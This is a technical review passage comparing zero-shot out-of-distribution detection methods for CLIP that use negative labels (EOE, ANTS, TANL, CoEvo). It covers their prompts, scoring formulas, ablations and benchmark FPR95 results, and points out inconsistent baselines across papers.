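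## EOE and ANTS: negative labels written by language models

A language model can write negative labels instead of choosing them from a dictionary. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues) introduces EOE, which prompts a language model for likely outlier names before testing. Each kind of outlier has its own prompt, so the user has to specify in advance which kind to expect. *ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement. It gives probable OOD images from the test stream to a multimodal model and uses those images to estimate how to weight two kinds of negative text.

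On the OpenOOD benchmark, ANTS has an FPR95 of 60.98% on near-OOD data and 15.38% on far-OOD data, compared with AdaNeg's 67.51% and 17.31%. Its ablation is the clearest evidence so far that different proxies work better for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

### EOE's three prompts

Cao and colleagues divide OOD detection into far, near and fine-grained tasks, and use one prompt for each. All three prompts are meant to elicit names of things that look like the ID classes but don't belong to them.

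The far prompt contains all the ID names, with instructions to summarise them into broad categories and then give names that "visually resemble these broad categories but have no direct relation" to them. For the 101 dishes in the Food-101 dataset, GPT-3.5 returned names such as "orchid", "sunflower" and "neon graffiti".

EOE uses the near prompt on one ID class at a time to get the names of look-alikes from "broader and different domains". For "horse", GPT-3.5 returned "zebra", "giraffe" and "deer". EOE collects three names per class and removes any that match an ID name.

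The fine-grained prompt is for ID classes that all belong to one type, such as birds or cars. The language model gets a list of the known classes and has to name others of the same type, so a list of dog breeds should produce more dog breeds.

The generated names can help even when they don't match the real outliers. For example, with ImageNet-10 as the ID set, one generated name was "submarine". Photographs of steam locomotives, which were OOD, were closer to "submarine" than to any other name on either list, and that made them easier to detect.

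Neither the near nor the fine-grained prompt fits ImageNet-1k well. The near prompt rules out names from the same group as the ID class, so it should not return "foxhound" for "beagle". The fine-grained prompt would allow "foxhound", but it assumes all ID classes are of one type, and ImageNet-1k includes both dogs and kitchen tools.

### EOE's score

NegLabel adds up the softmax shares of all the ID names. EOE instead takes the largest share among the ID names and subtracts a fraction β of the largest share among the generated names:

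$$S_{\mathrm{EOE}}(x) = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{ID}} p_i(x) - \beta \max_{k\,\in\,\text{generated}} p_k(x)$$

Here p is a name's share in a softmax over both lists, with a temperature of 1, and β is 0.25.

The subtraction matters because, at a temperature of 1, all the shares are nearly equal and a single name hardly affects the total. Suppose there are 1,000 ID names and 500 generated names, and two images both have similarity 0.25 to their best ID name. The closest generated name has similarity 0.20 to the first image and 0.30 to the second. That difference changes the softmax total by less than 0.01%, so without the subtraction the two images get almost the same score. Subtracting lowers the second image's score to about 3% below the first's, which is substantial when all the scores are so close together.

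The table gives FPR95 in percent with ImageNet-1k as the ID set and 500 generated names. The NegLabel row repeats Jiang and colleagues' results.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.92 | 37.59 | 44.71 | 57.85 | 42.77 |
| EOE, β = 0 | 24.34 | 31.04 | 38.92 | 55.87 | 37.54 |
| EOE, β = 0.25 | 12.29 | 20.40 | 30.16 | 57.53 | 30.09 |
| EOE, β = 1 | 7.47 | 17.92 | 28.04 | 75.04 | 32.12 |
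| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |

EOE matches NegLabel on SUN and beats it on Places with a twentieth as many labels. On Textures it is no better than MCM, and a stronger penalty (a larger β) makes it much worse. The choice of labels may explain this. Cao and colleagues print a list of 300 that GPT-3.5 produced for ImageNet-1k with the far prompt. Almost all of them name landscapes, weather, flowers or night skies, and none describes a surface pattern. A larger β therefore does little to lower the scores of texture images, but it lowers the scores of ID photographs taken outdoors.

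The list also repeats whole runs of entries several times. Repeats do not affect the subtracted term, which depends only on the best match. This may be why 300 names did hardly better than 100, with an average FPR95 of 32.94% compared with 33.36%. The list includes "Underwater coral reef" and "Majestic volcanic eruption", although ImageNet-1k has classes for coral reefs and volcanoes. These are false negative labels, and deleting exact matches with class names would not remove them.

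### What happens when the user declares the wrong task

EOE's names stay fixed during testing, so they are static proxies. They are tailored to a particular kind of outlier only if the user picks the right prompt. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and reran the near and fine-grained tests with the far prompt. In the fine-grained tests, half of a dataset's classes were ID and the other half were OOD. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

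| ID and OOD classes | MCM | EOE, matching prompt | EOE, far prompt | True OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.47 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-20, ImageNet-10 | 17.40 | 13.93 | 11.40 | 0.20 |
| Bird species | 83.58 | 74.74 | 77.84 | 61.23 |
| Car models | 83.99 | 76.83 | 76.24 | 58.31 |
| Dishes | 43.38 | 37.95 | 39.98 | 11.34 |
| Pet breeds | 63.92 | 52.55 | 67.27 | 29.17 |

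The matching prompt won four of the six comparisons, but only one by a wide margin. On pet breeds, the far prompt was 15 points worse and did worse than even MCM. The far prompt's two wins suggest that the division into tasks is only a rough guide to which names will work.

As the last column shows, using the true names would cut the error for dishes by more than two thirds, so the generated names miss a great deal there. For birds and cars, even the true names leave an FPR95 of about 60%. CLIP has trouble telling these bird species and car models apart, and choosing different words from the same vocabulary is unlikely to help much.

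On the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD, EOE lowered MCM's FPR95 from 79.40% to 73.63% on NINCO but only from 88.71% to 85.99% on SSB-hard. Stronger language models did not help on NINCO, where FPR95 stayed between 72.9% and 73.8% when GPT-4 or any of three other models replaced GPT-3.5. But on Textures, GPT-4 lowered FPR95 from 57.55% to 53.65%.

### How ANTS selects images to learn from

Zhu and colleagues' main criticisms of EOE, besides its need for a declared task, are that it generates labels without having seen any outliers and that its near prompt produces look-alikes for every ID class, even though the outliers usually resemble only some of them. ANTS addresses both problems by starting from test images.

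ANTS scores the images in the test stream with NegLabel and discards those that score 0.9 or higher, since they are probably ID. It keeps the lowest-scoring half of the rest and treats these mined images as examples of the outliers it faces.

ANTS keeps the lowest-scoring half of the images below 0.9, so its highest admitted score depends on the data, while AdaNeg's cutoff is fixed at 0.25. Suppose 1,000 images score below 0.9 and ANTS keeps 500. If most of them are textures with scores near zero, the 500th image might score 0.15. If most are unlisted dog breeds, it might score 0.7, and AdaNeg's cutoff would leave out most of the dogs. A higher cutoff also admits more ID images.

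Like AdaNeg, ANTS selects images with NegLabel's fixed score, so errors in the text it generates cannot influence which images it selects next. When Zhu and colleagues replaced NegLabel's score with MCM's weaker one, ANTS still outperformed the earlier methods they compared it with.

### Sentences for far-OOD, look-alikes for near-OOD

ANTS gives the mined images to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. It uses two prompts.

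The first prompt asks for "a short and concise description of this image" that does not name the ID class CLIP predicts for it. One answer describes a boat floating on the water under a cloud. Leaving out the name presumably keeps the description from attracting ID images of that class. ANTS collects 10,000 such sentences, prompting repeatedly for the same images if it has too few. It uses them as NegLabel uses its words, with the same softmax score, temperature and groups of 100.

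Unlike a dictionary word, a sentence can describe several things in a photograph at once. The sentences average 8.4 words. Longer ones worked less well because they added words that did not help distinguish the images, and descriptions of under three words also did worse.

Sentences can fail to separate near-OOD images from in-distribution ones. For example, "A dog is standing on grass" describes a foxhound and a beagle equally well, so adding it as a negative label lowers the scores of both.

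The second prompt is meant for these cases. ANTS counts how often CLIP assigns the mined images to each ID class and keeps the 8% of classes with the highest counts (80 of ImageNet-1k's 1,000). It then gives LLaVA a mined image with its predicted class name and asks for the names of five classes that look similar to both. One answer was "donut", "pastry", "muffin", "bread" and "croissant". ANTS collects 10,000 of these labels and computes a second NegLabel-style score from them.

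The restriction to 80 classes limits how much look-alike labels lower the scores of ID images. If all the outliers were foods, look-alikes of "beagle", such as "foxhound", would help detect none of them. They would still lower the scores of ID dog images, which would lower the threshold and let more foods pass as ID.

AdaNeg stores images as proxies, while ANTS turns them into text. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage because ANTS does not have to combine image and text scores across the modality gap.

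### The adaptive weight

ANTS combines the sentence score and the look-alike score with a weight λ:

$$S(x) = \lambda\, S_{\text{sentence}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{look-alike}}(x), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

Here a is the average sentence score of the mined images and b is their average look-alike score. The mined images are probably OOD, so a good score should be low on them. The lower a is compared with b, the more weight the sentences get.

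If the outliers are far-OOD and the mined images average 0.1 on the sentence score and 0.7 on the look-alike score, then λ = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the outliers are near-OOD and the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, then λ = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

The weight λ affects how well the detector separates similar images. Suppose a beagle image has a sentence score of 0.95 and a look-alike score of 0.70, and a foxhound image has 0.90 and 0.20. With λ = 0.25, the totals are 0.76 for the beagle and 0.38 for the foxhound. With λ = 0.75, they are 0.89 and 0.73, so the gap shrinks from 0.39 to 0.16.

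All images in a batch share the same weight, sentences and labels, so these are task-adaptive proxies. Zhu and colleagues describe λ as approaching 1 for far-OOD data and 0 for near-OOD data. The formula gives more moderate values unless one of the scores stays close to 1 on the mined images. For example, when a is 0.1, b has to be 0.9 for λ to reach 0.9.

### The ablation: different text for different outliers

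The table gives FPR95 in percent on the OpenOOD benchmark, with ImageNet-1k as the ID set.

| Negative text | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel's words | 68.18 | 27.34 |
| Sentences, without mining | 74.48 | 43.87 |
| Sentences from mined images | 73.70 | 19.22 |
| Look-alikes for all ID classes | 74.36 | 53.82 |
| Look-alikes for the 8% subset | 63.11 | 23.44 |
| Sentences and subset look-alikes, equal weight | 62.05 | 21.65 |
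| Sentences and subset look-alikes, adaptive weight | 60.98 | 15.38 |

Sentences from mined images beat the subset look-alikes by 4.2 points on far-OOD data and lose to them by 10.6 points on near-OOD data. The two rows use the same encoder, form of score and number of labels, and differ only in their text. Earlier comparisons were harder to interpret because CSP's broad phrases helped far-OOD detection and hurt near-OOD detection by smaller margins, and LAPT's near-OOD gain came with a training run.

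Compared with NegLabel's words, the sentences lower far-OOD FPR95 by 8.1 points but raise near-OOD FPR95 by 5.5 points, so a set of proxies can improve one kind of detection while worsening the other.

The look-alikes are less one-sided. When restricted to 80 classes, they do better than NegLabel on both kinds of outlier, so a single set of labels can do fairly well on both if it suits the outliers in the stream. Without the restriction, the look-alikes do worse than NegLabel on both, and their far-OOD FPR95 more than doubles. On far-OOD data, restricting the classes matters more than choosing between sentences and look-alikes.

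Other lists of look-alikes for every class may do better than the one that failed here. Rozumnyi and colleagues' static list of siblings for every class beat distant dictionary words on their near-OOD images.

Combining the two kinds of text with the adaptive weight beats using either kind alone on both benchmarks. The adaptive weight gains 6.3 points over equal weights on far-OOD data but only 1.1 on near-OOD data. On near-OOD data, even equal weights are slightly better than look-alikes alone, so it matters little exactly how ANTS sets the weight. On far-OOD data, equal weights are worse than sentences alone because the look-alikes contribute too much.

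The two kinds of text in the ablation differ in more than their closeness to the ID names, since the sentences describe whole scenes and the look-alikes are names of objects. The results show that a different kind of text works better for each kind of outlier, but not whether distance from the ID names is the reason.

The settings probably also favour these datasets, because Zhu and colleagues varied subset size and sentence length on NINCO and Textures, which are both in the benchmark. They note that 8% is not the best subset size for every dataset.

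### Where ANTS improves on other methods

Nearly all of ANTS's near-OOD gain over AdaNeg comes from SSB-hard, where its FPR95 is 62.73%, compared with AdaNeg's 74.91%. On NINCO, ANTS reaches 59.23% and AdaNeg 60.10%. NegRefine reaches 61.96% on NINCO without using the test stream, so generating text from test images improves little on better static words there.

On near-OOD data, ANTS trails LAPT by about two points and DynProto by almost 17 points. But LAPT needs a training run and DynProto uses labelled ID images, and ANTS needs neither.

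On the four-dataset benchmark, ANTS has an average FPR95 of 11.20%, compared with 18.92% for AdaNeg and 14.69% for NegLabel's score with the true OOD names. ANTS beats the true names on all four datasets, possibly because a description covers everything visible in a photograph, while the class name covers only the labelled scene.

Many Places images show ImageNet-1k objects, so a detector that correctly accepted them would have a higher FPR95 on Places than the 20.21% ANTS has. ANTS probably learns what Places photographs look like in general, and so rejects some that do show an ID object.

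### Inconsistent baselines between papers

Zhu and colleagues conclude that EOE performs poorly on near-OOD images when there are many ID classes, but Cao and colleagues report that it clearly improves on MCM. The table lists the published results on the OpenOOD benchmark, in percent.

| Method | Published with | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
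| MCM | EOE | 84.06 | 69.48 | – | – |
| MCM | ANTS | 79.02 | 60.11 | 68.54 | 84.77 |
| EOE | EOE | 79.81 | 71.65 | – | – |
| EOE | ANTS | 82.93 | 66.94 | 46.73 | 89.14 |
| NegLabel | AdaNeg | 69.45 | 75.18 | 23.73 | 94.85 |
| NegLabel | ANTS | 68.18 | 76.92 | 27.34 | 93.30 |

EOE's near-OOD FPR95 is 4.3 points lower than MCM's in Cao and colleagues' own test but 3.9 points higher in the ANTS comparison. Between the first paper and the second, EOE's FPR95 rises by 3.1 points and MCM's falls by 5.0, so the change in the baseline accounts for more of the reversal. EOE has a better AUROC than MCM in both papers.

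MCM's AUROC differs by more than nine points between the two tests. A few badly scored ID images could not cause a gap that large, so the tests must have differed in a way that affected most images. A different text template or temperature is a plausible cause.

The ANTS table seems to mix results from different sources. Its figures for MCM and AdaNeg match those in the AdaNeg paper (Zhang and Zhang) to the second decimal, but its figures for NegLabel do not. The mismatch is surprising because Zhang and Zhang also co-authored ANTS.

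The size of the gains depends on the baseline. On far-OOD data, the subset look-alikes reach 23.44%, which is 3.9 points better than the NegLabel result in the ANTS paper but only 0.3 points better than the one in the AdaNeg paper. Against the AdaNeg paper's NegLabel result, the look-alikes would help near-OOD detection but barely change far-OOD detection. The comparison between sentences and look-alikes does not depend on the baseline, because Zhu and colleagues measured both themselves.

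The uncertainty is even larger on near-OOD data. Wu and colleagues' NegLabel results on SSB-hard and NINCO average about 78%, nearly ten points worse than the NegLabel figure in the ANTS paper. That gap is larger than ANTS's 7.2-point gain over its own NegLabel baseline. Differences of a few points between methods from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which is better, and results from a single experiment deserve more weight.

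ANTS's own results also vary. Its FPR95 on Textures is 18.52% in the four-dataset comparison and 16.50% in the OpenOOD comparison. An appendix table in one version of the paper gives 27.45% for Places instead of 20.21%, and an average of 13.31% instead of 11.20%. ANTS outperforms AdaNeg and CSP by either average, but it is clearly ahead of using the true OOD names only by the 11.20% average.

### One weight for a mixed stream

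The benchmark presents each OOD dataset separately, so ANTS receives only one kind of outlier in each run. A deployed system may receive near-OOD and far-OOD images together, but ANTS has only one weight for each batch.

Suppose half the mined images are far-OOD and half are near-OOD, with the same averages as in the earlier example. Then a is 0.45, and b and λ are both 0.55. This λ is close to the equal weighting in the ablation, which was 1.1 points worse than the adaptive weight on near-OOD data and 6.3 points worse on far-OOD data.

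The mining step could cause a larger problem. Suppose 1,000 images score below 0.9. Half are far-OOD images with scores near zero, and the rest are near-OOD and ID images with higher scores. ANTS keeps the lowest-scoring half, all of which are far-OOD. The sentences then describe only far-OOD content, the 80 classes are those that the far-OOD images matched, and the weight favours the sentences. The near-OOD images would get text and a weight suited to far-OOD images, and the ablation suggests that this could be worse for them than NegLabel's words.

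Zhu and colleagues recognise that both kinds of outlier may occur together, but they tested them only in sequence, running NINCO before Textures and then the reverse. ANTS kept performing well in both orders. This suggests that it can adjust when the outliers change, but the tests don't show whether one weight can work for both kinds at once. A separate weight for each image would avoid the problem, but each weight would be estimated from much less evidence.

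### The cost per image

On an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, Zhu and colleagues measured 392 images per second for EOE, 384 for NegLabel, 370 for AdaNeg and 356 for ANTS. That is about 2.8 milliseconds per image for ANTS and 2.6 for NegLabel. EOE's language model runs only before testing, so it does not add to the time per image.

The figure for ANTS is surprisingly low for a method that runs a seven-billion-parameter model during testing. Zhu and colleagues attribute the speed to a small model and fewer mined images. The extra 0.2 milliseconds per image come to about 12 seconds over 60,000 images. If a single description takes half a second, 12 seconds are enough for about 25 descriptions, while 10,000 would take well over an hour. The measured speed must therefore either come from a setup with very few calls to LLaVA or leave most of those calls out.

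Memory use is a more definite drawback, and Zhu and colleagues name it as a limitation. Seven billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 14 GB, compared with roughly 0.2 GB for AdaNeg's cache. Larger models did better on near-OOD images, which are harder to detect, but not on far-OOD images, so using a smaller model to save memory would reduce accuracy on the near-OOD ones.

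## TANL and CoEvo: negative words chosen during testing

TANL and CoEvo also find their negative text during testing, but they take it from a dictionary instead of a language model. Both start from tens of thousands of words and use the test images to choose among them. Zhang, Varma and colleagues introduced TANL (test-time activated negative labels) in *Activation Matters*, and Tang and colleagues introduced CoEvo (cross-modal proxy evolving).

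TANL and CoEvo perform about equally well on the four-dataset benchmark, each with an average FPR95 less than half of NegLabel's. On near-OOD data, TANL reaches an AUROC of 84.53%, compared with 75.37% for CoEvo and 75.18% for NegLabel. The table gives FPR95 in percent on the four-dataset benchmark.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
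| AdaNeg | 0.59 | 9.50 | 34.34 | 31.27 | 18.92 |
| CSP | 1.54 | 13.66 | 29.32 | 25.52 | 17.51 |
| NegLabel's score with true OOD names | 1.47 | 7.11 | 25.32 | 24.88 | 14.69 |
| CoEvo | 0.53 | 4.42 | 23.51 | 12.42 | 10.22 |
| TANL | 0.42 | 3.53 | 21.90 | 13.38 | 9.81 |

### How TANL measures a word's activation

Zhang, Varma and colleagues define the activation of a word w on a set of images X as the average softmax share that w receives when it competes with all C ID names and all N dictionary words:

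$$\mathrm{Act}(X, w) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{e^{s(x,w)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{s(x,y_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(x,w_j)/\tau}}$$

Here s is the cosine similarity, the y_i are the ID names, the w_j are the dictionary words and τ is 0.01. A useful negative label has a high activation on OOD images and a low one on ID images, so TANL ranks the words by the difference:

$$D(w) = \mathrm{Act}(X_{\text{OOD}}, w) - \mathrm{Act}(X_{\text{ID}}, w)$$

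This difference corresponds to p₂ − p₁, the gap between the OOD and ID match probabilities in Jiang and colleagues' binomial formula. NegLabel chooses words far from the ID names to make this gap large, whereas TANL estimates the gap from images.

Using the true labels of ImageNet and Places, Zhang, Varma and colleagues found that only a small group of NegLabel's words responds strongly to Places images. Most respond about equally to both datasets, and some respond more to ImageNet. Detection was best with a short list of the words that responded most strongly, and got worse as the other words were added.

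The supplement to *Activation Matters* lists words from the top and bottom of the ranking for four OOD datasets.

| OOD dataset | Words at the top | Words near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | western poison oak, blue-eyed grass, poison oak | siberian crab, iditarod |
| Textures | grating, polka dot, pothole | capuchin, iditarod |
| SSB-hard | yellow-banded, square-tailed, nyala | chelonian, nonvenomous |
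| NINCO | cephalopod, fire extinguisher, caecilian | dwarf birch, capuchin |

Several words near the bottom are false negative labels. The Iditarod is a sled-dog race, and ImageNet-1k has classes for huskies and dogsleds. A capuchin is a monkey with its own ImageNet class, and "chelonian" covers turtles and tortoises, which ImageNet also includes. TANL can identify such words because ID images activate them.

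The values of D are small because there are so many words. An even split among the 70,000 dictionary words and 1,000 ID names would give each about 0.000014. "Grating" had a D of 0.0022 on Textures, about 150 times that.

### Estimating activation without labels

Test images aren't labeled as ID or OOD, so TANL keeps two queues of 300 image vectors each, one for probable ID images and one for probable OOD images. New vectors replace the oldest ones. Before testing, TANL fills the ID queue with text vectors of ID names and the OOD queue with vectors of random-noise images.

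TANL sorts images using the threshold γ that splits its last 20,000 scores into the two tightest groups. It adds an image to the OOD queue if the score is below 0.8γ and to the ID queue if the score is at least γ + 0.2(1 − γ). With γ = 0.6, the cutoffs are 0.48 and 0.68, and images that score between them enter neither queue.

With such short queues, a single OOD image with half of its softmax total on one word adds 0.0017 to that word's activation, almost enough to match "grating". TANL selects 1,000 words, so its list is roughly the words that the most recent OOD images matched best, about three per image.

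AdaNeg sorts images with NegLabel's fixed score, but TANL uses its own score, which depends on the words it has already chosen. Better words therefore improve the sorting, which leads to better words. When Zhang, Varma and colleagues removed this loop by sorting with the initial words throughout, near-OOD FPR95 rose from 60.06% to 63.00% and far-OOD FPR95 from 17.21% to 19.04%.

The same loop can amplify errors, a risk that Balachandran analysed for caches. TANL is partly protected because a word that matches a misplaced ID image loses rank if similar images are in the ID queue. But the ID queue holds 300 images for 1,000 classes, so at least 700 classes have no image in it at any moment.

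Zhang, Varma and colleagues tested this risk by deliberately misplacing images from the first batch of 256. TANL remained better than NegLabel until the share of misplaced images exceeded about 80%. This suggests that TANL can withstand a bad start, but its queues are so short that later images soon replace the first ones, so a stream that keeps producing errors would be a harder test.

The loop may not be necessary for far-OOD detection. *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks words by the same difference in activation but sorts the images with NegLabel's fixed score. With 500 words, its average FPR95 on the four-dataset benchmark is 9.80%, compared with 9.81% for TANL.

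### Weighting the words by rank

TANL's score gives more weight to higher-ranked words. It computes NegLabel's score with only the top word, then with the top two, and so on up to all M = 1,000 words, and averages the results:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{P}{P + N_1 + \dots + N_m}$$

P is the sum of e^{s/τ} over the ID names, and N_j is e^{s/τ} for the word ranked j-th. The top word affects all 1,000 terms of the average, while the last affects only one.

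Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 to its best ID name and 0.32 to one negative label, and the other words are too dissimilar to matter. Any term that includes the negative label is 0.12, and any term without it is close to 1. The image scores 0.13 if the label ranks tenth and 0.91 if it ranks 900th.

With NegLabel's groups, such an image scores 0.99 no matter which word it matches, even if the word names the unlisted dog breed in the photograph. TANL can reject that breed if earlier images have moved its name near the top of the ranking, and it still mostly ignores matches with low-ranked words.

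Zhang, Varma and colleagues also tried weighting words explicitly by activation. Multiplying each word's e^{s/τ} by its weight gave an average FPR95 of 10.95%, slightly worse than ranking. Multiplying the similarity s by the weight gave 99.96%. At a temperature of 0.01, a weight of 1.5 raises a similarity from 0.20 to 0.30 and multiplies the word's e^{s/τ} by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a few words dominate the score of every image.

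### How far TANL adapts to the single image

All images in a batch share the same 1,000 words in the same order, so TANL's proxies are task-adaptive. TANL computes each activation as 95% of the queue's value plus 5% of the current batch's, which gives the batch a small extra influence. Lowering the queue's share below 95% made detection worse, which Zhang, Varma and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the batch.

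If the batch contains only one image, this step becomes specific to that image. An image that gives half of its softmax total to one word would add 0.025 to that word's activation, more than ten times the value of "grating", and the word would probably rank first. But TANL makes this adjustment only after classifying the image as clearly OOD. If it classifies the image as clearly ID, it instead removes the image's best-matching words from the list. A batch of one therefore mostly reinforces the initial classification. TANL still worked at that batch size, though larger batches gave better results.

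### TANL on near-OOD, far-OOD and altered images

TANL's improvement over AdaNeg on OpenOOD is almost entirely on near-OOD data, where its FPR95 is 60.06% and AdaNeg's is 67.51%. On far-OOD data the two are practically tied (17.21% and 17.31%). Most of the near-OOD gain comes from SSB-hard, where TANL has an FPR95 of 62.51% and AdaNeg 74.91%. On NINCO, the figures are 57.61% and 60.10%. TANL's near-OOD FPR95 is also about one point lower than that of ANTS, which needs a seven-billion-parameter model. DynProto (44.28%) and online prototype learning (52.86%) are still clearly better.

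TANL has a lower average FPR95 on far-OOD datasets than the fixed list it replaces, but it appears to do more than ten percentage points worse on OpenImage-O. Its FPR95 there is 39.95%, while NegLabel's published results imply about 26% and the NegRefine paper lists 28.62%. TANL's lower average depends on Textures, where its FPR95 is 11.22%. Its FPR95 on iNaturalist is 0.47%.

One plausible reason is that OpenImage-O consists of varied Flickr photographs, so words that suit the last 300 outliers are much less likely to suit the next one than they would be with textures or plants. TANL also gives up NegLabel's long, general list, which may work better when the outliers have little in common.

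Zhang, Varma and colleagues also ran the full-spectrum version of OpenOOD, which adds images to the ID set from ImageNet-C (photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs). The detector should still accept these images because they show ID classes. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Method | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
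|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.02 | 85.37 | 68.54 | 69.87 |
| NegLabel | 69.45 | 76.25 | 23.73 | 33.30 |
| LAPT | 58.94 | 71.18 | 24.86 | 33.07 |
| TANL | 60.06 | 68.71 | 17.21 | 22.48 |

The altered images make every method worse. LAPT narrowly beats TANL on the standard near-OOD test but loses to it on the full-spectrum one, perhaps because LAPT's prompts come from training images that look different from the altered ones. With the altered images included, TANL's lead over NegLabel grows from 6.5 to 10.8 points on far-OOD data and shrinks from 9.4 to 7.5 points on near-OOD data. TANL may do well with altered images because they can enter the ID queue, and words that match them then rank lower as negative labels.

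With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, TANL improves on AdaNeg's near-OOD FPR95 by only about one point (57.74% against 59.07%). In the medical test, it accepts 39.06% of the CT scans, while NegLabel and AdaNeg accept all of them. Zhang, Varma and colleagues nevertheless expect specialised fields to limit the method, because WordNet has few medical terms and CLIP handles medical images poorly.

### Which parts of TANL matter most

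Most of the gain comes from selecting activated words. With NegLabel's plain score and no groups, the selected words alone lowered the average FPR95 on the four-dataset benchmark from 25.40% to 12.91%, and the rank-weighted score lowered it to 9.81%. On OpenOOD, selection from the queues alone gave an FPR95 of 61.57% on near-OOD and 17.52% on far-OOD data. The batch adjustment and the new score together improved these figures by only 1.5 and 0.3 points.

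Most of the useful information comes from the images in the OOD queue. Ranking words only by their activation on probable OOD images worked nearly as well as ranking them by the difference between their activations on probable OOD and probable ID images. Ranking them only by low activation on probable ID images worked much worse. This makes sense because most dictionary words have a low activation on ImageNet photographs, so low activation doesn't show which ones match the outliers.

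TANL is also much less sensitive to the choice of dictionary than NegLabel. Its near-OOD FPR95 was 60.06% with 70,000 words, 60.52% with 140,500 words and 60.36% with a different list of 270,200. NegLabel's error rose steadily as its pool grew, whereas TANL gives a low rank to words that match no photograph, without any special rule.

Good negative words can also make up for a weaker image encoder. With CLIP's small ResNet-50 encoder, TANL's average FPR95 on the four-dataset benchmark was 10.37%, only slightly worse than its 9.52% with the larger ViT-L/14. NegLabel's was 30.70% with the small encoder and 24.81% with the large one.

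### CoEvo's two criticisms of earlier methods

Tang and colleagues argue that a fixed list of negative words covers the space outside the ID classes only sparsely, so it misses words that would suit a particular image. They also argue that image-text similarities become unreliable when the images drift towards a new domain during testing but the negative words stay the same. They note that AdaNeg adapts its image proxies but not its words.

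The first criticism is consistent with the evidence that better words help, but sparse coverage can't be the whole problem. NegLabel gets worse when its list grows beyond 10,000 words, so which words a method adds matters more than how many.

The second criticism is harder to assess. CLIP's encoders stay fixed, so a given image always gets the same vector, and drift can only mean that different kinds of image arrive. Tang and colleagues use ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID images, not sketches or corrupted ones. The full-spectrum test would address their concern more directly, but they do not report it. CoEvo also keeps the ID names fixed, although drift in the ID images would change their similarity to those names too.

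### How CoEvo updates its words and images

CoEvo starts with NegLabel's 10,000 words or CSP's 9,493 labels. It also has an image cache organised like AdaNeg's. For each test image, it does the following:

1. It computes one score from the words and another from the cached images, both in the form of NegLabel's score, and combines them with weights of 0.8 for words and 0.2 for images.
2. It compares the result with a threshold that it sets in the same way as TANL. Images close to the threshold change nothing.
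3. If the image looks OOD, CoEvo adds the five dictionary words closest to it that are not yet on the list. If the image looks ID, CoEvo adds the five words farthest from it.
4. It files the image in the cache under the best-matching label, with a replacement rule like AdaNeg's.
5. It recomputes both scores and combines them with the weights reversed, 0.2 for words and 0.8 for images. This second result is the final score.

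CoEvo is sample-adaptive in step 3, where it adds words that suit the current image. It also weights the cached images differently for each test image, as AdaNeg does. The added words stay on the list, so they also affect later images.

The two kinds of added words have very different effects. Suppose an image has similarity 0.25 to its best ID name and 0.27 to its best negative label, which gives it a word score of 0.12. Five new words with similarity 0.29 each would lower the score to 0.004. The image already looked OOD, so the new words mainly help with similar images that arrive later.

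The farthest words have almost no effect on the image that triggers their selection, because a word with similarity 0.05 adds almost nothing to a softmax in which the ID name has 0.30. Tang and colleagues expect these words to broaden coverage for other outliers, but they do not test this half of the rule separately. NegLabel's 100 most distant words were nearly useless, and the farthest words from an ID photograph may often be of the same kind.

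They also do not state a maximum length for the list. If the list kept every word added to it, a pool of 70,000 words would run out after about 12,000 updates, and it would then contain the entire dictionary, including the words that NegLabel's distance rule excluded.

Tang and colleagues justify the reversed weights by arguing that words are more reliable while the cache is nearly empty and images are more reliable once it has filled up. But their method reverses the weights each time it processes an image, so the first image of the stream gets the same final weights as the last. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues handle this problem more directly in their classifier for ID images, where the weight of the image-based part starts near zero and reaches its maximum after about 200 test images.

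The reversal may help for a different reason. The first score decides what enters the cache, and it relies mostly on words, so errors among the stored images have less influence on what CoEvo stores next. The final score can then rely on the images without affecting what is stored. Tang and colleagues found that reversing the weights worked better than keeping them the same, with the largest difference near the chosen setting of 0.8.

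CoEvo processes 408 images per second, compared with 504 for AdaNeg and 962 for NegLabel on the same hardware. It kept its advantage on SUN when ID and OOD images were very unequal in number.

### Updating words, images or both

Tang and colleagues tested the two kinds of update separately on the four-dataset benchmark, starting from NegLabel's words. The table gives averages in percent.

| Words updated | Images updated | FPR95 | AUROC |
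|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 24.97 | 94.56 |
| yes | no | 21.77 | 95.38 |
| no | yes | 17.41 | 96.99 |
| yes | yes | 10.22 | 97.95 |

Updating the words alone lowers FPR95 by 3.2 points, and updating the images alone lowers it by 7.6. Updating both lowers it by 14.8 points, four more than the two separate reductions combined, so the updates reinforce each other.

CoEvo gains little from words alone, apparently because it adds them to NegLabel's original 10,000, so the harmful ones stay on the list. TANL replaces that list with 1,000 selected words and gains 12.5 points without storing images as proxies.

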